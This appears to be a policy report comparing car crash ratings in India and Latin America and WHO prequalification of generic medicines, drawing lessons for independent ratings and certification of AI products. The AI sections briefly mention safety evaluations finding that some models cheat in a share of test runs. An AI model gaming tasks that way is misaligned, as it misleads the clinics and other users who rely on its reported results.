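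India then introduced legal requirements in stages. Frontal and side crash tests became compulsory for new models on 1 October 2017. The government then required anti-lock brakes in all new cars from April 2019, a driver's airbag from July 2019 and a front passenger's airbag from the end of 2021. In January 2022 the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, approved a draft rule requiring six airbags, but he later postponed it by a year and dropped it in September 2023.

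India's rating programme, Bharat NCAP, published its first results in December 2023, when two Tata models earned five stars. Its rulebook, the Automotive Research Association of India's *Bharat New Car Assessment Program* (2023), uses the same point thresholds as Global NCAP. The carmaker volunteers a model and pays for the test and the car. Officials choose the car at random from the factory or a dealer and must test the base variant, whose safety equipment is standard on every version of the model. A carmaker can pay to have a better-equipped version rated too, but the base rating appears beside it.

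Testing in India costs about 6 million rupees per model, compared with 25 million abroad, and the programme has rated more than 30 models, according to The Pioneer's *Cars will face tougher safety checks from 2027* (2026). An official quoted in IANS's *Bharat NCAP 2.0, PM-RAHAT will advance road safety in India* (2026) said 12 of about 18 carmakers had volunteered vehicles. The rest include any carmakers that expect poor ratings, so the published ratings probably overstate the safety of the market as a whole. The government can nominate a model for testing in the interest of public safety, which would help if it chose cars from makers that have not volunteered.

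Progress has also been uneven. In April 2024 Global NCAP reported some of its last Indian results, under a stricter protocol introduced in 2022. The Kia Carens, which had three stars under the old rules, scored zero because of dangerous forces on the driver's neck, even though it had six airbags and a stronger body than before. Kia changed the seat belts and airbags and the car regained three stars, but the zero rating still applies to cars built before the change. The Mahindra Bolero Neo scored one star. The Honda Amaze fell from four stars to two, mainly because the test had become harder and Honda had not updated the car to match.

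Both the ratings and the law are about to get stricter. A draft described in Autocar India's *Bharat NCAP 2.0 to come into effect from October 2027* would score cars out of 100, with 55 points for crash protection and the rest for pedestrian safety, crash avoidance and safety after a crash. Five stars would need 70 points at first and 80 from 2029. A car without curtain airbags and stability control as standard would get no stars. Tougher compulsory crash tests will also take effect in phases between October 2027 and 2032, according to Hindustan Times' *India's tougher crash tests for carmakers and the Bharat NCAP star rating* (2026). Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory emergency braking for all cars from October 2032* describes a separate draft that would require automatic emergency braking in new models from 2030 and in all cars from 2032.

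### Latin America and the deaths that better cars would prevent

Latin America also used both ratings and law. Latin NCAP began publishing crash ratings in 2010, and Brazil required front airbags and anti-lock brakes in all new cars from 2014. Brazil's rules specify equipment, whereas Regulation 94 specifies how well a car must protect its occupants. Inspectors can check equipment cheaply, without a crash test, but equipment doesn't guarantee protection, since the Carens scored zero despite having plenty of airbags.

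In May 2020, Kavi Bhalla and Kevin Gleason of the University of Chicago published in The Lancet Global Health the best-known estimate of what better cars could achieve in the region. According to UChicago Medicine's *Study shows how low-cost auto safety features would reduce traffic deaths*, they used counterfactual analysis, which compares the present with an imagined case in which every vehicle has a given safety feature.

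The calculation uses the number of deaths, the share of vehicles that already have the feature and the share of deaths it prevents. As an invented example, suppose one type of crash kills 1,000 people a year, stability control prevents 30% of these deaths in cars that have it, and 40% of cars already do. There would be about 1,136 deaths a year if no car had stability control and about 795 if every car did. Fitting it to the remaining cars would therefore prevent about 205 of the current 1,000 deaths.

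The Inter-American Development Bank's *Improving the Crash Safety Performance of Vehicles Saves Lives* (2020) estimates that better vehicle design would prevent about 33,000 road deaths a year in Latin America and the Caribbean, or 28% of the total. Stability control and anti-lock brakes together would prevent 22,800, wider use of seat belts 14,200, car fronts that do less harm to pedestrians 7,100 and frontal airbags 4,100. These figures add up to more than 33,000 because several features could prevent the same death. Airbags, which dominated the argument in India, would save fewer people than getting passengers to wear the seat belts that almost every car already has.

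All of these deaths are estimates from a model. The researchers took the effectiveness of each feature from studies of real crashes, but a feature may work less well on worse roads or with drivers who do not wear belts. A law also applies mainly to new cars, so it would take many years to approach the modelled scenario. Latin NCAP's *More Than 440,000 Deaths And Serious Injuries Could Be Prevented* (2016) summarises a study by Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, which estimated that UN rules in four large countries would save 40,000 lives by 2030. That is roughly 3,000 a year, less than a tenth of the Chicago estimate. The two figures do not conflict, because the laboratory counted only people in cars in those four countries, but a minister should expect something closer to the lower figure in the first decade.

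Antona-Makoshi, Muslim and colleagues (2023), including Bhalla, applied the same method to Southeast Asia in *Estimated potential death and disability averted with vehicle safety interventions*. They too found that stability control, combined with anti-lock brakes, would bring the largest benefit. Neither model can show whether ratings or law work better, because the estimated benefit of a feature is the same whatever leads a company to fit it.

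### Did ratings or law do the work?

Volkswagen's withdrawal of the basic Polo, more than three years before India's crash rules took effect, is the clearest case of a rating alone changing what a carmaker sold. But the Polo already had a sound body, so Volkswagen only had to stop selling the version without airbags. Nissan had to do more for the Datsun Go, and by the time it agreed to do so, a minister had told parliament that crash tests would become compulsory once India's new laboratories were ready. Nissan may have been responding to the bad publicity, the coming law or both.

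The same problem affects the Kwid. Renault sold the early version despite two years of headlines about zero-star cars. The later version met a UN standard that India was just bringing into force, so Renault had both a legal and a commercial reason to improve the car.

Some evidence suggests that buyers cared about safety. Ward reported in 2018 that the Kwid with the optional airbag had become the best-selling version, and Toyota said its Indian sales rose 19% in the eight months after it made airbags standard. Neither report proves that safety increased sales, although Ward thinks the Kwid's sales do. Buyers may have wanted other features of that version, and Toyota's sales might have risen without the airbags. Still, both reports weaken the industry's 2014 claim that Indians would not pay for safety.

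Ratings alone did not ensure that the cheapest versions had airbags. The Kwid's airbag was still an optional extra in May 2018, so buyers who could not or would not pay for it went without. From July 2019 the law required a driver's airbag in every new car. But the law did little to push makers beyond the minimum. The Carens was legally on sale when it scored zero, and Kia improved it because of the rating.

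The ratings may also have helped bring about the law. In November 2014 the top official at India's transport ministry called the results "a wake-up call to industry" and promised a national rating programme. If the tests led the government to introduce crash rules sooner, the ratings deserve some credit for the law's effect. But the government was already building crash laboratories, so it might have introduced the rules anyway. Most of the evidence for the timing of these events comes from Global NCAP, which campaigned for both measures and has an interest in their success.

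Experience in rich countries does not settle whether ratings or regulation did more to make cars safer. The Inter-American Development Bank calls market forces, in the form of NCAP ratings, the stronger influence there, while UChicago Medicine reports Bhalla's view that regulation is key but public knowledge matters too. Better vehicle design accounts for about half of the fall in American road deaths, but that figure combines the effects of ratings and regulations.

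Researchers could learn more by comparing death rates for the same model before and after its redesign, and for similar models that nobody tested. Such work is rare in poorer countries, even for other kinds of vehicle safety. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions*, a survey of published research, found 106 studies of vehicle features and protective gear such as helmets. About 85% came from high-income countries, none came from Latin America, and none was an experiment. Testers have found that particular cars now protect dummies better, and it is reasonable to infer that these cars protect people better too.

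### What a public rating for AI would need

Crash ratings changed Indian cars because outsiders ran the tests, used the cheapest version on sale and published a result any buyer could understand. A rating for AI products would need all three features.

A safety test's independence depends on who pays for it as well as who runs it. In 2022 Maruti Suzuki's chairman responded to a run of one-star results by claiming that airbag manufacturers largely funded Global NCAP. The charity could answer that no component maker had ever paid for its crash tests. An AI tester would likewise need to run its tests without money from AI companies. It should also use an ordinary customer account, so that the provider cannot give it a safer version than the public gets.

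The American government's test of GLM-5.2 meets this condition because CAISI did not need the maker's permission. AILuminate, a set of safety tests that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, is less independent because the consortium's members include companies whose models AILuminate grades. Gray Swan is a private company, so buyers would need to know which AI developers are its customers.

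The cheapest version is harder to identify for AI than for a car. Bharat NCAP counts only safety equipment that comes with every version of a car. The equivalent for an open-weight model is to test it without added filters, as CAISI did. For a hosted model, it is to test the lowest-priced one still on sale, including older models. A buyer who judged Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by the company's flagship, for example, would be badly misled about how often Flash cheats.

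Published AI ratings concentrate on general models from large developers, which is a little like rating an engine supplier but not the car. Even a test of the cheapest general model would miss derivatives such as Sunflower.

Existing AI ratings do worst on readability. The GLM-5.2 assessment is a technical report for specialists. Gray Swan publishes percentages for 17 tests, and a clinic manager cannot easily tell whether cheating in 8% of runs is acceptable in a system that books appointments. AILuminate's grades, from poor to excellent, are much easier to understand. The letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are too, but they describe companies' safety practices, so the clinic cannot tell from them which product to choose.

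Like a minimum standard, a star rating for AI would have to cover one use in one language, such as medical advice in Swahili. The caps in crash ratings are also worth copying. A medical system that often gives wrong doses for children should get no more than one star, however good its other answers are. Bharat NCAP prints the test's year and version with each rating, and cancels the rating if a design change affects safety. An AI rating would need the same rule, although it would be harder to enforce for hosted models.

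A bad rating might still affect an AI developer less than it affected Volkswagen, which was selling cars to the people who read the results. Alibaba gives Qwen away and earns nothing directly when a Ugandan developer downloads it. The companies and ministries that build services on such models have more to lose from a bad rating, so rating the finished service would probably have more influence. Ratings for misuse also carry a risk that crash ratings do not, because a fraudster may well use them to find the model that refuses least.

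## How are cheap generic medicines kept up to standard?

A crash rating can only influence people who choose their own car, whereas a donor or health ministry buys pills in bulk for many people on HIV treatment in Africa. The biggest donors pay only for medicines that the World Health Organization (WHO) or another trusted body has assessed, so makers of generics go through an assessment that no law requires. Nobody insists on quality for patients who buy from a pharmacy or a market stall. Pooled surveys suggest that about one in eight medicines in low- and middle-income countries fails a quality test, although the true share could be much higher or lower.

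### How an HIV pill gets onto WHO's list

WHO began assessing vaccines for UNICEF in 1987 and added medicines in 2001, starting with antiretrovirals, which control HIV. It had listed more than 1,700 health products by the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). WHO also estimates that 70% of countries have regulators too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines properly, so an outside assessment is useful to them.

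The usual first treatment for HIV is a daily pill called TLD, which combines tenofovir, lamivudine and dolutegravir. A company that wants its version on the list first checks that WHO has invited applications for that medicine, as WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees* explains. WHO updates the invitations as treatment changes, and its *23rd Invitation to Manufacturers and Suppliers of Medicinal Products for HIV Infections* (2025) added a pair of long-acting injections. The company then sends a dossier of evidence on how it makes the medicine and how the medicine behaves in the body. WHO screens the dossier before assessing it in full. If a strict regulator has already approved the medicine, WHO mostly just confirms that the company is offering the same product.

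The central evidence for a generic is a bioequivalence study. The company only has to show that its tablet puts the same drugs into the blood in about the same amounts and at about the same speed as the reference product, without repeating the long trials that showed the original drugs work against HIV. WHO's *Notes on the Design of Bioequivalence Study* (2024) recommends giving healthy adults, on an empty stomach, one tablet of either the generic or the reference product. A week later they take the other, so each person serves as their own comparison. By then the level of dolutegravir, the slowest of the three drugs to leave the body, has halved about 12 times and almost none remains. The researchers take frequent blood samples for the first three hours, when levels peak, and can stop sampling after 72 hours.

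For each drug, they compare the generic with the reference on two measures, the highest concentration and the total exposure over time. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) must lie entirely between 80% and 125%, so a generic can fail even if its average is within those limits. In an invented example, 24 volunteers absorb on average 92% as much of each drug from the generic as from the original. Tenofovir levels vary by about 20% in the same person from one dose to the next, so the interval runs from roughly 83% to 101% and the tablet passes. Lamivudine levels vary by about a third, which widens the interval to between 78% and 108%, and the tablet fails. With 32 volunteers and the same average, it would just pass. A company whose tablet is slightly different therefore has to pay for a bigger study. If the tablet is very different,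 it will fail however many people the company recruits.

WHO inspects the laboratories that run the studies as well as the factories, because an unreliable laboratory produces unreliable results. In April 2025 it inspected Advity Research in Hyderabad, which had run a bioequivalence study of TLD. Once the evidence and the sites pass, WHO adds the medicine and its factory to the list and later publishes summaries of what it found. WHO added Cipla's TLD, made in Goa, to the list in April 2019, according to WHO (2024).

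### Staying on the list

WHO's *Requalification of FPPs* (finished pharmaceutical products) requires the maker of a listed generic to submit a new quality review of the product after five years, or earlier if WHO asks. WHO also re-inspects factories and tests samples from the field.

Universal Corporation, a company near Nairobi that belongs to India's Strides Pharma, has been through most of this process. In November 2022 it told WHO that Kenya's medicines regulator had passed on complaints about its TLD, including black spots, chipped tablets and discoloured seals. WHO inspected the factory for four days the following March, its eighth inspection there. By then the company had recovered stock from 1,412 of the 1,454 recipients it had supplied across 47 counties. It changed its manufacturing and packaging instructions, and WHO published its report only after the company had dealt with every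 failing the inspectors found. WHO returned with UNICEF in September 2024.

In 2023, Universal became the first African company with a prequalified TLD, according to WHO's *Redefining the HIV response in Africa through local production of medicines* (2025). The Global Fund (2025) then bought enough of it to treat 72,000 people a year in Mozambique. A poor country's regulator had noticed the defects and WHO had checked that the company fixed them, and neither could easily have done both.

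The scheme faced its biggest test in 2004, when WHO inspected the outside firms that ran bioequivalence studies for Indian drug companies. It removed three of Ranbaxy's HIV medicines and two of Cipla's because the studies no longer proved that the drugs matched the originals. Hetero withdrew six more and Ranbaxy another eight. Between April and November, 19 generic antiretrovirals left the list and only a handful remained, aidsmap reported.

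The problem was with the test evidence, and the tablets may have been fine. aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list* traces the first removals of Ranbaxy medicines from the list to discrepancies in the testing firms' records. Seven of the company's medicines returned after other laboratories repeated the tests. Cipla's two medicines were also relisted, according to aidsmap's *Two Cipla antiretrovirals return to WHO prequalification list*.

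Patients still needed treatment in the meantime, and a standard is hard to enforce when few other products meet it. In late 2004, WHO advised patients to switch to another listed medicine if they could, and otherwise to keep taking the one it had just delisted, because stopping treatment was more dangerous, as The Advocate (2004) reported. It advised against switching to medicines it had never assessed.

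### Why companies submit to a scheme with no legal force

WHO's *General Information* on the list calls approval of a medicine the "sole prerogative of national authorities". WHO cannot fine a company or stop it selling an unlisted medicine. Companies apply for listing because they need it to sell to the largest buyers.

The most important of these for TLD is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which gives grants in about 140 countries. Under the policy in its *Invitation to Manufacturers* (2026), grants can pay for a medicine for one of the three diseases only if the medicine meets the receiving country's rules and has passed an outside assessment. WHO prequalification or approval by a strict national regulator counts. Registration "for export only" does not, so a company can't use a rich country's name for a product that that country's regulator never cleared for patients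 there. Unitaid, which funds new health products for poor countries, and the Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis medicines, have similar rules.

*Navigating Complexity to Improve Global Access* (Urli Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2022), by Duke University researchers and a coalition of health organisations, puts the market for prequalified products at $3.5 billion. A company has to pay fees and often upgrade its factory to enter this market. If it later loses its listing, it can lose several of the world's largest customers at once.

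A rule this strict could leave patients without a medicine when too few products qualify. The Global Fund therefore has an Expert Review Panel, which can clear a medicine for a limited time. The panel mainly considers medicines with fewer than two qualified versions on the market. The factory must already have passed inspection, and in most cases WHO or a strict regulator must have accepted the full application for review. Donors can then buy the medicine sooner, but the company still has to go through the full assessment. The Global Fund's *Opportunity for Evaluation of Finished Pharmaceutical Products Lenacapavir for Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (2026) opened this route to makers of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections in people at risk.

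### The American route

The United States set up a second route for PEPFAR, the HIV programme it launched in 2003. PEPFAR buys only antiretrovirals that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or tentatively approved, according to the FDA's *President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)*.

Tentative approval lets PEPFAR buy generics for patients abroad when a patent or other exclusive right still blocks their sale in the United States. The FDA holds these generics to the same standards for safety, effectiveness and quality as any medicine for Americans. It reviews the applications faster than usual and notes that the generics usually save the programme money. The first 200 antiretroviral applications to gain full or tentative approval included 30 solid forms made specifically for children, according to the US government's *PEPFAR* announcement.

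WHO adds many of these medicines to its own list based on the FDA's work, and the Global Fund accepts tentative approval directly, so a company can reach all of these buyers with one assessment. The American route also shows that poor countries don't always have to accept lower standards to get low prices. Generic HIV medicines met the American standard and were still cheaper than the originals, because much of the original price reflected patents. The same may not be true of products where safety itself is expensive.

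### What surveys find on the open market

A donor's rule covers only the medicines the donor buys. Kenyans who need an antibiotic may buy it from a private pharmacy, a market stall or a website. WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) identifies informal markets and online sellers as common sources of bad medicines. High prices for genuine products lead people to buy from these sellers.

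A single factory can supply both channels. WHO's 2023 inspection of Universal Corporation covered only the products that WHO had prequalified or that UNICEF bought, although the company made all its tablets, syrups and capsules in one building. Better air filters or record-keeping may have improved the other medicines too, but WHO did not check those medicines.

In the surveys, a substandard medicine is a genuine, authorised product that fails its specification, perhaps because of poor manufacture or storage. A falsified medicine misrepresents its identity, contents or source. *Prevalence and Estimated Economic Burden of Substandard and Falsified Medicines* (Ozawa, Evans and colleagues, 2018) pooled 96 studies with 67,839 samples and found that 13.6% of the samples were substandard or falsified. *Characterizing Medicine Quality by Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Levels* (Ozawa, Chen and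 colleagues, 2022) updated the work with 130 studies and 95,520 samples and found 12.4%.

| Share of samples failing | 2018 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| All medicines | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| Africa | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| Asia | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Malaria medicines | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Antibiotics | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Blood pressure medicines | no separate figure | 20.5% |
| HIV medicines | no separate figure | 3.4% |

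The small fall in the overall figure is not evidence that medicines got better, because the second review drew on many of the same studies as the first and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Most failures were less serious than outright fakes. In the 2022 review, about one failed sample in seven contained less than half the stated active ingredient, which the researchers treated as a sign of probable falsification. About a quarter contained less than 80%. Other failures included smaller errors in the dose and tablets that did not dissolve properly. The overall failure rate counts a pill with slightly too little of its drug the same as a pill made of chalk, so it is a poor measure of how many patients the medicines harmed.

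### How far to trust these rates

Studies in the 2018 review found failure rates from 0.1% in an Indian survey to 92.7% in a Cambodian one. Almost all of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as what they tested and where, rather than chance. The average failure rate therefore does not describe any particular country.

The sampling method makes a large difference to the measured failure rate. Many researchers use convenience sampling, which means buying from whichever shops are easy to reach. Studies that did so found a failure rate of 7.1%, compared with 17.4% in studies that sampled at random. Perhaps the easily reached shops were larger and better run. But convenience sampling could just as well raise the rate, if researchers go to a market because they have heard it sells fakes.

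Small studies found a much higher share of bad medicines than large ones, with 34.4% in studies of 50 to 99 samples and 7.0% in those of 1,000 to 9,999. One likely reason is that a small survey with alarming results is easier to publish than one that found nothing wrong, and the 2018 review found statistical signs of this bias. Studies using the Minilab, a portable laboratory in a suitcase, also reported a low failure rate of 7.7%, but Ozawa and colleagues warn that the Minilab often misses substandard medicines.

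Shops sell different amounts, so even a survey of randomly chosen shops would not give the chance that a patient takes a bad pill. Suppose a town has one hospital pharmacy that sells 900 packs a day, 2% of them bad, and nine stalls that sell 100 packs a day between them, 30% of them bad. If surveyors bought the same number of packs from each of the ten sellers, about 27% would be bad, compared with under 5% of the packs that patients take home. A health minister deciding where to send inspectors needs to know which of these figures a survey has measured.

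### Are prequalified medicines better?

Researchers could test the effect of prequalification by buying listed and unlisted versions of the same medicine in the same towns and comparing how often they fail. Neither pooled review splits its results this way, so neither can show how much of the difference in quality comes from prequalification.

HIV medicines had the lowest failure rate of any group in the 2022 review, as one would expect if donor rules work. But only eight studies in the review tested them, and the confidence interval runs from zero to 8.1%. The low rate may also partly reflect how patients get HIV medicines. Unlike antibiotics, they usually come from clinics over many years, which gives street traders less opportunity to sell fakes.

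The evidence on malaria medicines makes the donor explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. The Global Fund applies the same quality rule to the malaria medicines it pays for, yet nearly a fifth of samples failed. Many people with a fever buy their own treatment, which the rule doesn't cover. The same may be true of drugs that control bleeding after childbirth. WHO prequalifies some of them, but 46.6% of samples failed in the 2022 review. Storage may explain many of these failures, since oxytocin, the most common of these drugs, loses strength in heat.

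### Slow, narrow and dependent on donors

Urli Hodges and colleagues followed 26 products through the WHO prequalification system and interviewed 24 experts. Santos and Fletcher (2022) reported in *Despite Reforms, WHO ‘Prequalification’ Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent* that a full assessment took 17 months on average and the shorter routes took six. Only ten of the 26 products were medicines, so these averages are at best a rough guide to the wait for a generic pill. Companies also cause part of any delay by sending incomplete evidence. The coalition behind the report campaigns for faster access to new products, so it has less reason to dwell on the risks of a hasty review.

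Its complaint about secrecy is more convincing. WHO did not publish how many applications it received, so outsiders could count the medicines that passed but not those that failed. The programme also relied heavily on consultants, who did not always assess dossiers consistently, and its small staff had to manage many small grants.

The narrow range of diseases reflects who was paying. Prequalification of medicines began with HIV and spread to malaria, tuberculosis, reproductive health and several other areas. WHO has recently added human insulin and some biological cancer drugs. WHO does not name high blood pressure among the areas in its 2026 fact sheet, although about a fifth of blood pressure medicines failed in the 2022 review. Adding a disease to the list would not be enough, because companies would also need a buyer who required the listing.

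WHO has tried to shorten the wait. Since 2024 it has assessed products while its experts are still writing the treatment guidelines that recommend them, instead of afterwards. WHO doesn't say in the fact sheet how much time this has saved. It also shares its full reports with national regulators so that they can register a listed medicine without repeating the work. Urli Hodges and colleagues found that this speeds up national approval.

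Cuts in foreign aid in 2025 and 2026 threaten both the assessors and the demand for their work. WHO faced a $500 million gap in its salary budget for the following two years, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *WHO to prequalify ‘lenacapavir’ for HIV treatment, prevention*. It is unclear how much of that gap fell on prequalification. In July 2025, WHO warned that changes in donor funding were straining national budgets and putting HIV testing at risk.

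The loss of demand could do more lasting damage. If a donor stops paying for TLD and a health ministry takes over, the donor's quality rule no longer applies, and a ministry short of money has a strong reason to take the lowest bid. Many governments already consult WHO's list when they buy for themselves, so quality need not fall. It will depend on whether they require a listing in their tenders or treat it as advice. The Global Fund was still applying its rule in spring 2026. There seem to be no figures yet on whether fewer companies are seeking a listing or more unlisted medicines are reaching public clinics.

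### Which AI purchases have a buyer like this?

Prequalification works where one organisation pays for a large share of the market and refuses to buy anything that has not passed. Some AI purchases could meet that condition. A health ministry buying a symptom checker for every public clinic can refuse to pay for one without a certificate, as can a donor funding the project or an education ministry choosing an AI tutor for all its schools. WHO has begun to assess one kind of AI software, which reads chest X-rays.

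Most of the AI use described so far has no such buyer. JibuDocs in Nairobi chose an open-weight model itself, and Curacel buys Chinese models for its own insurance work. A nurse who asks a free chatbot about a dose is in much the same position as a patient buying medicine at a market stall. With open-weight models, a large buyer would have to set conditions for the company that builds the finished service.

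The buyer would also need to know that it was getting the product that passed. WHO tells UN agencies to accept a listed medicine only from the factory named on the list. An AI contract would need to name the model version and the languages it was tested in, and require a new test when either changed.

A health ministry would also need a second supplier. If a country's clinics all depended on one AI system and it lost its certificate, the ministry could face the choice WHO faced in 2004, between a product it no longer trusted and no product. The Global Fund begins to worry when a medicine has fewer than two qualified versions. For medical advice in Luganda or Kannada, even one certified system would be a start, and a small country's ministry may have to join with others before any company thinks the certificate is worth getting.

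## Who can test and certify where the regulator is small?

A ministry that requires a certificate needs somebody competent to issue one. For medicines, ten African countries now have a regulator that WHO considers stable and well functioning, and others can use existing assessments by WHO or a stronger regulator. Most poorer countries have neither option for AI. Foreign test results could help, mainly with dangers that are the same everywhere, but a country still needs its own people to judge whether a system gives safe answers in its languages.

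### What a regulator needs

A medicines regulator needs trained staff, access to a laboratory, the legal authority to refuse a product, and steady funding. Trained staff are usually the scarcest of these. Pharmacists can assess most generics, but assessing a new drug also requires toxicologists who can interpret animal studies, and Africa probably has few of them.

Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues (2025) compared six of Africa's strongest medicines regulators in *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities*. Staffing ranged from 1.76 per million people in Tanzania to 30 in Egypt. A country of 20 million would have 35 staff at Tanzania's rate and 600 at Egypt's. According to the study, all six regulators had too few staff for their duties. In South Africa, new applications waited about a year before anyone began to assess them.

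A regulator's legal authority affects how it can fund itself. Zimbabwe's medicines regulator is funded entirely by fees, and Tanzania's gets only 12% of its funding from the government. They can charge these fees because no company may sell a medicine without applying to them. An AI office that cannot require applications cannot fund itself this way, so it depends on the finance ministry or donors.

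### How WHO grades medicines regulators

WHO introduced its Global Benchmarking Tool in 2016 to find out what each regulator lacks. The tool covers nine functions, including factory inspection, laboratory testing and monitoring of side effects, and divides them into more than 268 sub-indicators, according to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*. Each regulator receives a maturity level from 1 to 4. A regulator at level 1 has no formal approach, and one at level 2 mostly reacts to problems. A regulator at level 3 has a stable system that performs most core functions well, and one at level 4 also improves continuously.

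No African country was at level 3 in 2017. *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* records that Tanzania reached it in 2018 and Ghana in 2020. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). The others are Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Counting from 2017 slightly exaggerates the progress, because the tool was only a year old and a competent regulator might not yet have been assessed. Ten is fewer than a fifth of the African Union's 55 members.

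Rwanda had the quickest recorded rise. Keyter, Sithole and colleagues (2026), in *The World Health Organization Coalition of Interested Parties Network*, report that the country's regulator went from level 1 to level 3 in two years after a network of donors and technical agencies increased its support in 2023. But the network had held its first pilot meeting with Rwanda in January 2020, so the full effort took closer to five years. Bangladesh joined the same pilot earlier, in September 2018. According to Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo (2026), in *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa*, its regulator still fell short of WHO's standard for vaccine-producing countries in January 2026, so a Bangladeshi company that had held a national licence for a cholera vaccine since 2020 could not apply for prequalification.

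The donors' network put more than $235 million into over 50 countries between 2023 and 2025, an average of about $4.7 million each. That average is only a rough guide to the cost of reaching level 3, since it leaves out earlier support and any spending by the governments themselves. Keyter and colleagues, several of whom work for WHO or its partners in the network, give no cost for any single country.

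A regulator can also hold Level 3 for some products and not others. In 2024, South Africa and Egypt held it for vaccines but not for medicines. A WHO official interviewed for *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024) said that the benchmarking tool exists to build capacity and was never meant to decide whose approvals other countries should trust. WHO keeps a separate list for that purpose, based on how regulators perform in practice. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo report that all 39 national regulators on that list are from high-income countries.

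### Using somebody else's assessment

A small regulator can use another authority's assessment in reaching its own decision, an approach called reliance. WHO's main scheme of this kind is collaborative registration, which *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* traces to a 2012 pilot with Zimbabwe and nine other countries.

The process begins when a company with a prequalified medicine applies to sell it in, say, Zimbabwe. The company submits the same dossier that WHO approved and allows WHO to share WHO's findings. These include the results of WHO's assessment, factory inspections and product tests, according to its *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*. WHO puts them on a secure website that only named officials who have signed confidentiality agreements can open. If a strict national regulator assessed the medicine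 first, WHO also shares that regulator's unredacted reports and a list of the changes the regulator has since accepted (WHO, 2025).

Zimbabwe's regulator can then skip the full assessment and the factory visit. It still has to confirm that the product is the same one, apply its own rules, such as those on labelling, and make the decision. Slides by WHO (2017) list its options, including accepting WHO's conclusion, checking it, organising a second review, or disagreeing and giving reasons. It has 90 days from receiving the reports to decide, and another 30 to inform WHO and the company. It remains legally responsible for the medicines it lets onto the market.

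Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the median time for collaborative registration at 90 days, compared with about two years through the ordinary route. Reported times are longer in Zimbabwe, where Owusu-Asante and colleagues found that approval in 2023 took an average of 31 months for a generic given a full review and ten months for a prequalified medicine. The ten months start with the company's application, which can wait six months for an assessor, while WHO's 90 days start only when the regulator receives the reports. The ten-month average also covers only five medicines.

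By 2023, 59 countries had joined the scheme for medicines, but only a fraction of them had completed a registration through it. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo describe the procedure as more cumbersome than WHO intended. It is also voluntary for both sides, so it doesn't help a country if the company never applies there.

Reliance fails if the regulator cannot tell whether it has the same product. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that WHO requires diagnostic tests to have the same version, product codes, manufacturing site and quality system. Outside WHO's scheme, regulators often lack the information to check. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite a 2021 study that found that the American and Canadian regulators did not publish the full composition of generics or the factory addresses. A smaller regulator might know that the FDA had approved a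 pill but be unable to confirm that the pill it was reviewing was the same.

### Pooling the work across Africa

Neighbouring countries can also assess a medicine together. In the East African Community, the median time for a joint assessment fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). A similar scheme in southern Africa, ZaZiBoNa, assessed 333 applications in its first decade, with a median time of 12 months. But its members do not consistently act on the joint recommendations, so a company may still have to wait after a favourable review.

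The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, is supposed to extend such cooperation to the whole continent. It began full operations in October 2025. A year later, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). That month the agency inaugurated seven expert committees, including one for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies. It also opened one centre to train regulators and another to advise manufacturers.

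The agency leaves national decisions to national regulators. Its director general, Delese Mimi Darko, wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that it will connect and strengthen those regulators, and that its early advice to manufacturers is non-binding. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that the agency needs $100 million for its first five years. Its committees are too new to have results, so the East African figures are better evidence of what pooling can do.

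### What AI regulators have to work with

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias, gives the most detailed account of AI testing capacity in poorer countries. It draws on interviews with 20 people who test or audit AI in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Dias wrote it for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups.

India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million. In 2025, the American AI safety institute received $82 million, Britain's $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. These sums may cover different activities, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Testing a given model costs about the same whoever does it, so India's population doesn't make its task cheaper.

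Computing probably doesn't use up most of such a budget. Stanford University's HELM, a broad set of tests from 2022, scored 30 models in 42 scenarios on measures such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI. If a GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, the whole exercise would have cost about $77,000, and India's $2 million would pay for about 26 of them.

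Many of the people Dias interviewed nevertheless called the lack of computing power a major obstacle. A university or charity has much less to spend than a government, and renting Google's most powerful machines costs about $64,000 a month. HELM's tests were also mostly question-answering, and testing an agent on a long task takes far more computing power. A country could avoid most of this expense by starting with question-and-answer tests of small models like Sunflower's.

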